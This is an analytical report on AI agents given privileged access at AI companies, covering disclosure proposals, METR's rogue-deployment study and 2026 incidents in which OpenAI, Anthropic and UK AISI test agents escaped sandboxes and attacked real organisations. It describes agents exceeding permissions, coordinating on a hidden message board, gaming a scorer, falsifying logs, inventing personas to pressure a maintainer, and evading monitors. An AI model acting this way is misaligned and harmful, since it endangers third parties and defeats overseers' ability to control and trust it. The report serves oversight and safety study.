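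Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this happened at the company. Staff wrote their own code until 2023. They then began asking chatbots for short pieces, which they copied into their files by hand, so the model had no access to anything. Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic launched in February 2025, could edit files directly. Later agents could also run the code and hand hours of work to other agents.

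Claude's share of the code added to Anthropic's codebase rose from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code to more than 80% by May 2026. A spokesperson had already put the figure at between 70% and 90% in January, according to Fortune (2026). These percentages don't measure how much access Claude had, but one of Anthropic's examples shows the connection. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs and found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic thought this would normally have taken two or three days. The engineer granted access for much the same reason that companies keep emergency accounts.

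Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April alongside Claude Mythos Preview, reports that staff were using the model for research, model training, security and the safeguards on public products, sometimes with little human involvement. The model had no permission to manage access controls. Even so, Anthropic said that limited access alone could not rule out any of the six routes to serious harm it considered, which included deliberately poor work on safety research. It also had to rely on the model not attempting such harm and on monitoring to catch any attempts. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low, but higher than for its earlier models. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said this standard of care would not be good enough for more capable models.

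### Two accidents with borrowed access

In December 2025 Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted and recreated a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour outage, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer using it had broader permissions than expected.

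Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said the same thing could have happened with any tool, or with an engineer working by hand. It then required a second person to review access to live systems. Amazon was right that the permissions were at fault, but an agent looking for a way to finish its task may use excessive permissions that an engineer might have for years without using.

In March 2026, an agent at Meta led to a data exposure without using any special permissions. It posted advice on an internal forum without the approval of the employee who had prompted it, according to Futurism's *Panic Stations*. A second employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data that they were not authorised to view. Meta confirmed the incident to Mann, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, and said nobody had mishandled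 user data. It also stressed that the agent had made no technical changes itself. Tighter limits on the agent's access to data would therefore not have helped, because the employee who made the change already had the rights to make it.

### What companies should report about internal agents

Both accidents became public through the press. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues propose more regular reporting by developers in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). They focus on models that do privileged tasks, meaning work that materially shapes a company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. These tasks include AI research, machine learning engineering, safety research, model evaluation, generating training data and maintaining core systems.

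Earlier researchers had defined internal deployment as use of a model that only its developer can access. Under that definition, a model no longer counts as internally deployed once its developer sells it to the public, even if agents running on it still have access to the training systems. Charnock and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it depends on what the model does.

They suggest questions in four categories and name one in each that companies should answer first.

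| Category | Question to answer first | Other questions they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones? | How much of the company's internal computing do they use? |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | How long do agents work without human direction? |
| Safety measures | What protections are in place? | How has the company stress-tested them? |
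| Governance | Which worrying behaviours does the company look for, and how will it respond? | Who has access to the models, and what uses are forbidden? |

The choice of first questions favours information that companies can give with little risk or expense. Some of the other questions matter more for privileged access. For example, a company might forbid uses such as access to clusters of AI chips, which Anthropic's engineer gave Claude. An outsider would need to know how often staff grant such access and who has to agree.

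Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly. The public would get a summary, and details that could help someone evade the safeguards would go only to regulators and trusted testers. They admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, since a company could understate the risks. But they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because published statements leave a record that regulators can use against them. This seems optimistic, because a false statement is only a liability if somebody finds out what really happened, and that usually requires access to the company.

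### METR's study of four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies also answered questions about how their staff used and monitored agents. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with each on which confidential information could be made public. It then published its assessment of the four together in May.

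METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents did significant engineering work at the companies. When progress was easy to check, as in finding software flaws or making a program faster, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and what the companies told it about their own use of agents.

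Most of the evidence about agents' motives came from difficult tasks. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish these tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. An agent therefore has a plausible reason to take extra computing power for a job, but much less reason to keep a hidden operation going once the job is done.

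An agent's opportunity to cause harm depends on its permissions and how it is monitored. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a podcast episode about METR's study, discusses "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent act without asking for approval at each step. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that the systems varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

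Part of this evidence came from a METR researcher, David Rein, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model. He got past the monitors with modest effort, but they could not read his notes. METR thought they would have caught him almost immediately if they could. The best models at the time had to reason in ordinary language to do anything difficult, so a model attempting this would have had to write its plan where a monitor could read it. This protection works only while models need to write their plans down and companies read what they write.

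METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The reassuring part of this conclusion depends on the company already investigating, and companies can be slow to start. Microsoft took more than a month to notice the hackers who had got in through its old test account.

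### How the companies' terms limited the study

Any company could withdraw from METR's study without public notice before it approved the release of its confidential information. The public therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR disclosed a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. The text omits some interesting supporting details without notice.

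METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected how hard it resisted their redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell which company's monitoring was weakest.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Most of these conditions would tend to make the companies look better, so they give more reason to doubt the reassuring findings than the warnings.

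Later evidence also supports the warnings. Anthropic's August risk report described a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary. In October, METR found several new vulnerabilities in a trial stress test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

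### Agents as insiders

If agents have the same access as staff, companies might protect themselves with the methods they already use against dishonest or careless staff. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make this case to the US government, which has put AI models on classified networks. They reduce the usual definitions of insider risk to two elements: authorised access, and actions that can cause damage, whether intentionally or not.

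Agents can meet both conditions. The second condition doesn't require malice, so it covers mistakes like Kiro's as well as deliberate sabotage. In experiments, models have leaked information, sabotaged work, tried to copy their own weights and lied about what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues caution that a model that does this in a contrived test won't necessarily do it in real use. They mainly object that most government rules on insiders refer to "a person" or to personnel, so an agent may escape checks that would apply to an employee with the same access.

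They recommend testing models under adversarial conditions before trusting them, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if the first two measures fail. These measures correspond roughly to vetting human staff, monitoring them and limiting their access. Several of the memo's contributors work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, so they have some stake in the first recommendation.

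Vetting works better for agents in one respect, because a company can put a model through thousands of trials that no job applicant would accept. But such tests can miss a lot, as Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview shows. Before making the model available in its staff's agent tools, the company spent 24 hours running about a dozen sets of checks. These found no coherent misaligned goals, but the most worrying behaviours emerged only later, during monitored use, according to *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card. However, IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model. Managers at nuclear sites mistakenly relaxed once employees had passed a background check, and an AI company could easily do the same with a model.

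Monitoring carries over best from staff to AI agents. A company can record every command an agent runs and read much of the reasoning behind it, which is far more than it could learn about an employee. But Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer already reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat site. That is useful, but a flaw that one copy of Claude had deliberately hidden from another would be harder to catch than these ordinary bugs.

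Limits on staff access can also be applied to agents, and a company can make them stricter. It can give an agent a login for one task and delete it an hour later, which would frustrate a human engineer. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), Google DeepMind's plan for controlling its internal agents, includes limits on their ability to coordinate, communicate and persist over time. But it also acknowledges that strict boundaries are hard to maintain because agents need deep access to do their jobs. If an agent works through an engineer's own account, the log shows one name for both and doesn't show which of them acted, the same problem CERT found with saboteurs' use of shared accounts.

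### Where the comparison fails

The insider risk from AI models differs from the risk posed by people, mainly because a company can run thousands of copies of one model, so Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the two "functionally indistinguishable". Google DeepMind estimates in its plan that fewer than 0.1% of human employees are insider threats, whereas the share could be close to 100% among a company's agents.

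If a company employs 1,000 people who each have an independent 1% chance of being dishonest, it should expect about ten dishonest employees. If it runs 1,000 copies of a model with a 1% chance of a hidden tendency to misuse its access, there is a 99% chance that no copy has the tendency and a 1% chance that they all do.

Two-person approval is weaker when two copies of the same model approve each other's requests. If two independent people each have a 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that both are is 0.01%. If a model has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that both copies are is still 1%, because they share the same disposition. A company would do better to have a human or a substantially different model give the second approval.

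The calculation changes if the tendency appears only in unusual circumstances. If an agent misuses its access once in every 100,000 tasks, a pre-release test with a few thousand tasks would probably miss it. But a company whose agents complete 100,000 tasks has a 63% chance of at least one incident, assuming the tasks are independent. The large number of copies makes an incident likely, but it also gives the company a chance to catch one early. Unlike an employer who catches one thief and learns little about the rest of the staff, the company would then know that every copy may have the same tendency and could withdraw the model everywhere.

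Motive also differs between human insiders and AI agents. Programmes against human insiders look for grievances and money troubles, but METR's findings suggest that companies should look for agents that are stuck on a difficult task, since that is when they tend to break rules. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which compares an AI safety argument with British guidance on human insiders, notes that some feared harms may never occur if an agent has no motivation to cause them. But a person can supply the motive. A dishonest employee could use an agent to gain skills they lack, or an outsider could manipulate an agent into helping without the company's knowledge.

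The threat of punishment has no obvious equivalent for agents. A court can imprison an engineer, and a dismissed engineer may struggle to find another job, but neither prospect would probably restrain a model. Deterrence can still work on the people who give agents their access, if the company records who they are. Amazon's requirement for a second reviewer applies to those people rather than to the agent.

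A company can, however, cut off an agent immediately, without a disciplinary hearing or notice period. To do that, it needs an up-to-date list of every login its agents hold. Agents start and finish far more often than employees join and leave, so their old logins are even easier to forget than those of the former employees in the CERT study.

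## July 2026: OpenAI's models leave a test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal hacking tests got out of their evaluation sandbox and onto the internet. They broke into parts of the model-sharing site Hugging Face and of OpenAI's own research systems. Nobody had told them to do either. A week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI found out that its models had carried it out.

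The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its products. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) called the immediate consequences limited but warned that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

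One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that only a few staff used. OpenAI never planned to release it, so it would never have received the safeguards that the company prepares for a launch.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Shared notes and used the internet without permission | One team saw some of this |
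| June 26–27 | Took control of a shared software service | Investigated an alert and let the tests continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests |
| July 8–10 | Got back onto the internet and shared notes again | Did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 19–20 | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Followed up an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

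### The safeguards OpenAI left off

The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. OpenAI ran them without the filters that block customers' high-risk hacking requests, and with models that refused less often than the public versions. Such tests usually aim to measure the most a model can do, and OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement about the incident, on July 21, that it had left its deployment safeguards off for this reason.

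OpenAI's public coding agents also run with standing instructions to stay within the bounds of the task and avoid harmful actions. Testers gave research models shorter, more generic instructions. OpenAI's only stated reason is the general one, that it wanted results to reflect a model's true abilities. That reason is weaker here, because an instruction to attack only the assigned program would not have stopped a model from showing how well it could attack that program. The public agents' instructions might also have discouraged some of the permitted hacking, but OpenAI could have written a set for the test.

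The test also lacked action review. In OpenAI's coding product, a second model can check any action that needs special permission before it happens, then block it or ask the user. A reviewer with the ordinary rules would keep interrupting a hacking test, and an unattended run has no user to ask. Here too, the test needed a reviewer with different rules rather than none.

The lack of chain-of-thought monitoring is the hardest omission to justify. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, such monitors already covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and a large majority of its internal use of coding agents. They did not cover these tests, so OpenAI monitored agents writing ordinary company code more closely than agents it had asked to hack. OpenAI explained that it had concentrated on coding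 work rather than research, a reason that has nothing to do with accurate measurement.

### The service it left open

The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but agents often need to install packages, or ready-made pieces of software, from public websites. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a product from the software company JFrog, inside its research environment. Artifactory fetched packages from outside and passed them to the sandboxes.

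OpenAI meant this to improve reliability and security, since the sandboxes did not have to contact public sites. But it gave many sandboxes access to one program that was connected to the internet. Their isolation therefore depended on Artifactory's security, and OpenAI was running agents in them whose task was to find flaws in software. The agents found several flaws in Artifactory that JFrog did not know about.

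OpenAI gave many research jobs the same Artifactory login so that agents could fetch packages. One login is easier to manage than thousands, and it may have seemed harmless for downloading public software. But the login also let agents leave files where other agents would find them, which isn't necessary for installing packages. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used these files as a message board, which they could start without exploiting any flaw.

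Sharing the login also made it harder to tell the agents apart. OpenAI had listed uncertainty about which job was responsible for network activity as one of the risks its controls were supposed to address.

OpenAI withdrew the shared login from new jobs in early July, and the agents soon had a message board that worked without it. The login had made the early coordination easy, but removing it sooner would probably not have been enough to stop the agents from coordinating.

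### Warnings from May to July

The message board began with a training task that containment had made impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents stored online, but its sandbox had no internet access. The agent kept trying for a long time and left a file in Artifactory in the process. Four days later, another agent was missing a file and wrote a note there asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the note and added their own.

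By May 26, agents had also reached the internet through Artifactory. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

On June 27 a security tool detected suspicious activity inside the research network. Investigators traced it to an ExploitGym test and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before, which OpenAI's responders discovered only in July.

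They discovered it because the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' logins. Over July 5 and 6 it blocked the flaw that had given the agents control, limited what they could ask Artifactory to do, told JFrog about the flaw and built a fresh copy of the service, which also erased the message board. Tests resumed on July 7. At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI said it had believed the problem was fixed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

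These repairs made sense against an outsider, who would have to find another way in and might give up or go elsewhere, but OpenAI was about to restart the attacker in the same place tens of thousands of times. The research model had also done part of its training while the old message board and the internet route were working, so clearing a server could not remove what it had learned. On July 8, the day after tests resumed, agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

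### Why the early signs went no further

OpenAI staff spotted the activity first in May and again in June but did not stop it, so *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) is imprecise in saying that OpenAI missed several chances to spot it. When OpenAI resumed the tests in July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand what it meant, even though two groups of colleagues had already seen it.

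Part of OpenAI's explanation is that this kind of behaviour does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety incident and security incident. Understanding it took knowledge from several teams, including those for security, safety, alignment (making models behave as people intend) and the later stages of training. OpenAI has since been writing down which behaviours staff must report, which teams must respond and who may stop a run, which suggests that these rules were not clear in June.

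The tests' purpose may also have made the warnings easier to dismiss. Probing the company network is plainly suspicious when it comes from an accountant's computer, but during a hacking test it looks like a model doing what the testers asked. A researcher who sees agents leaving notes for one another may treat it as an interesting result about model behaviour and not think to tell the security team. When a test is exempt from the usual rules, it can be hard to say what counts as a violation unless somebody defines the limits beforehand.

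This is partly guesswork, because OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the June run continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, made the fair complaint that the technical report contains essentially none of the OpenAI employees' reasoning. The June decision was the best chance to prevent the attack, and other companies could learn more from it if they knew whether the staff lacked information, authority or a rule telling them what to do.

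OpenAI's wording varies on how serious the failure was. In the technical report, the company acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

Executives had also received a more general warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times investigation from September. Months before the incident, two employees had emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The Times had seen the messages. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no security measures.

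Executives apparently heard from the emails that OpenAI might fail to notice if agents misbehaved, but not that particular agents had misbehaved. The emails are therefore a different kind of evidence from the sightings of the message board. The account in which information got stuck among junior staff is incomplete, because executives knew monitors were missing. If the Times is right about the reply, speed was a reason OpenAI left the gap open, alongside any wish to measure the models accurately.

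### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. It had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had accessed its data.

On July 19 OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected with Artifactory. The cause was a new round of attacks on OpenAI's own research systems, which had played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. The group of models behind these attacks had broken into Hugging Face six days earlier, and OpenAI's monitoring never caught that intrusion.

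While investigating, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face logins in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and learned that it had already replaced two of those logins after its own breach. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its records, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI on its own. OpenAI stopped the tests and announced its role on July 21.

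More than two and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. Agents work so fast that a delay of a few hours can matter a great deal.

The agents had been making new logins, so a complete list of the ones OpenAI had issued would not have been enough to cut them off. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and shut 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

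### Tasks that no model had ever solved

Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The benchmark's creators had suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

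OpenAI wanted to find the upper limit of its agents' abilities, so it let some of them reason for far longer than its public products allow. This gave agents stuck on these tasks a lot of time to look for other ways to succeed. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. METR had reported in May that agents at four companies mostly broke rules when a task was difficult. ExploitGym contained many difficult tasks, and OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent.

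Training had also taught the research model that breaking out of bounds could be rewarded. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model.

OpenAI said at first that the models had attacked Hugging Face to steal test solutions. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' records with OpenAI's cooperation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Within hours of starting the new message board,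 agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject flags obtained improperly.

OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. According to OpenAI, the agents could not have improved their scores by attacking Hugging Face. Without the check, an agent could also have submitted an improper flag and passed. If nobody had inspected the scores, they would have exaggerated the models' hacking skill on the tasks the models found hardest. OpenAI had removed safeguards to measure that skill accurately, and it risked failing to do so without a monitor to expose the cheating.

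Tasks that every model fails don't help distinguish today's models, but the first solution to one would be an important warning. Leaving out the 198 tasks would have meant missing any such warning, and nobody has shown that all of them are impossible. OpenAI could instead have run them separately, with smaller reasoning budgets and a way for an agent to report that it was stuck. It had the information to do this before July, since the list came from its own past results.

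### What OpenAI's later tests can show

OpenAI has published several findings about how its missing safeguards would have performed. After the incident, it designed a test to measure how readily a model attacks the systems around it while working on ExploitGym. Running the model in the production harness with the production instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary. It identifies the production setup as ChatGPT's in one place and as that of Codex, its coding product, in another.

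A reduction of that size is impressive for a safeguard that takes so little effort, and even a much smaller one would have been worthwhile. But outsiders can't tell how many attacks would have remained. The reduction is measured against the lightweight instructions that OpenAI uses for research models, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. The figure also covers only the tendency to attack, not whether the production instructions would have lowered the legitimate scores.

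The number of agents matters too. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 on the message board, of which roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If every agent had been a hundred times less likely to join, about seven would have done so. Seven might have been enough, since a single agent found the first working Hugging Face logins and posted them for the rest. But most of the 700 joined an effort already under way, and with so few willing agents it might never have started. In that case, the instructions would have helped more than the hundredfold figure suggests. Testing agents one at a time cannot show which outcome was more likely.

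OpenAI also reported that its production filters would have flagged the models' high-risk answers in the ExploitGym tests as unsafe. This finding is less useful because it is as expected: the filters are designed to block hacking, and ExploitGym consists of hacking. They would have blocked the permitted work as well as the attack on Hugging Face, so using them would have prevented the incident only by stopping the test.

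Action review did better, and would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every incident run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI would still need to know how often it flags hacking that a test calls for. If it does so constantly, testers will be tempted to switch it off again.

OpenAI said that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

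This result probably makes the monitor look better than it is. When OpenAI reviewed its old records, it adjusted its monitoring methods to catch more of the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the current system includes those adjustments, OpenAI tested it on the case that had shaped it. A fairer test would use the monitor as it stood in early July, when it was already checking coding agents. A new incident that nobody had studied while building the monitor would be a better test still, because the next group of agents to misbehave may not use a message board or talk about a swarm, as these did.

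A monitor can also catch more harmful runs just by flagging more runs overall. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in this round of tests. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, staff would have to find the real alarm among 200 false ones. Judging the claim would therefore require the false alarm rate as well as the day's warning.

There is still good reason to think a monitor would have helped, because this kind of monitor reads the agents' reasoning, and the agents made little effort to hide it. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked login was "arguably unauthorized", and carried on. Many agents did try to falsify the records of their actions to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI said that no attempt it had observed changed the logs its graders and monitors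 ultimately see. These two accounts are hard to reconcile completely.

Someone also has to act on an alarm. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had a real alarm, and staff correctly worked out much of the cause but let the test continue. The claim about a day's warning holds only if they would have decided differently the next time. They might have, because an agent's written admission that it is exceeding its task is harder to dismiss than odd network traffic. Staff shut the tests down quickly once they decided to act, on July 19 and 20, so a day would probably have been enough.

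## July and August 2026: the incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had got onto the internet during hacking tests. Anthropic began the review and stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23. By the next day it had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) made them public on July 30. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people, using a connection the institute had deliberately given them.

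### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six in which Claude attacked real systems. Four of the six hit the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents, the earliest in April. All three incidents happened in environments that the testing firm Irregular had built.

Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's network and find hidden information. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the test machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

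Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27 and tried to notify the three organisations. It reached two, neither of which had noticed anything, unlike Hugging Face.

Anthropic's search had missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a third party in January. This brought the total to seven runs and showed that Irregular's tests had run with an open connection, at least some of the time, for about half a year. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training, and reported in September that it had found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

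These totals are a poor guide to how often Claude misbehaves. A model can attack an outsider only if the connection is open, and it has little reason to try if it can finish its task another way. In most of the runs, either the connection was probably closed or the model probably had another way to finish.

### What was switched off

Anthropic ran the tests without its usual monitoring for misuse or the filters that block customers' hacking requests. The models kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only versions. The tests ran on separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data.

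The test could not have run with the filters on. When Anthropic later tried several of them on the transcripts of the first three incidents, all of them reacted to the opening instructions, which described a hacking exercise. Anthropic said in July that its public safeguards would have blocked the attacks but, like OpenAI's, they would also have blocked the test.

The case for leaving out live monitoring was much weaker. Anthropic accepted that monitoring the tests live and checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. At the end of August, it said it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The models' safety training was the other protection for outsiders' systems, and only one of the seven runs ended with the model deciding to leave a real target alone.

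The type of monitor also matters. Anthropic tested an existing monitor that reviews transcripts after the event, and it flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions. Unlike OpenAI's agents, whose reasoning was frank, Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which misled the monitor. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's newer live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the company had built them after the incidents to catch this kind of failure.

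### How the models responded to signs that their targets were real

| Model | Runs | What it did to outsiders | How it treated signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's details | Almost always described the machine as part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Got into a company's live user database and, in one run, deleted an account | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
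| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's database | Decided that the internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's systems | Decided that the internet was a replica, but stopped when it recognised a real company |

In July Anthropic knew about only the last three models, of which Opus 4.7 was the oldest. In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the year on the machines was 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. The research model was the newest and the only one to stop when it recognised that a target was real. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving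 better, but said it would need more tests to be confident.

Three cases can't establish such a trend. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence. Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, while the research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, leaving it nothing legitimate to attack. Two of the three models appear in only one run each, so chance could explain much of the difference.

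It probably accounts for some of the research model's good behaviour. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised the real company and let it take up to ten more actions. The model stopped in only 5.5% of these replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if the model's decisions are closely linked, a run that doesn't stop early might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

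The fourth case doesn't fit the sequence either, because the oldest of the four models, the early version of Opus 4.6, was the most willing to give up. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. A fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working, and the model tried seven more times before the run ended. It was trying to stop because the task had become impossible, not out of concern for anyone else's systems.

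Anthropic has since compared its models in simulated exercises that could be solved only by breaking the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The rates for the released versions of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 21% and 22%, so the newest models did worse than older ones. Another set of simulations tested whether models would try to escape a sandbox during ordinary technical work. The rate of attempts was 56% for Opus 4.6, 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1. Whether newer models look better depends on the test, but Mythos 5 did badly on both.

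### The UK institute's open connection

The UK incident took place between July 25 and 28, while Anthropic was reviewing its transcripts. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had given its agents internet access to let them download tools and to make the results reflect what a capable human attacker could do. The institute had also switched off the developers' hacking filters, which it is allowed to do as a trusted tester. Both were standard practice in its hacking tests.

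The institute ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that harm had sometimes been avoided only narrowly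 and through human vigilance.

On the morning of July 28, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The institute had no monitor for the test itself, so detection depended on general network monitoring.

UK AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Microsoft had been similarly slow to reconsider its old test account.

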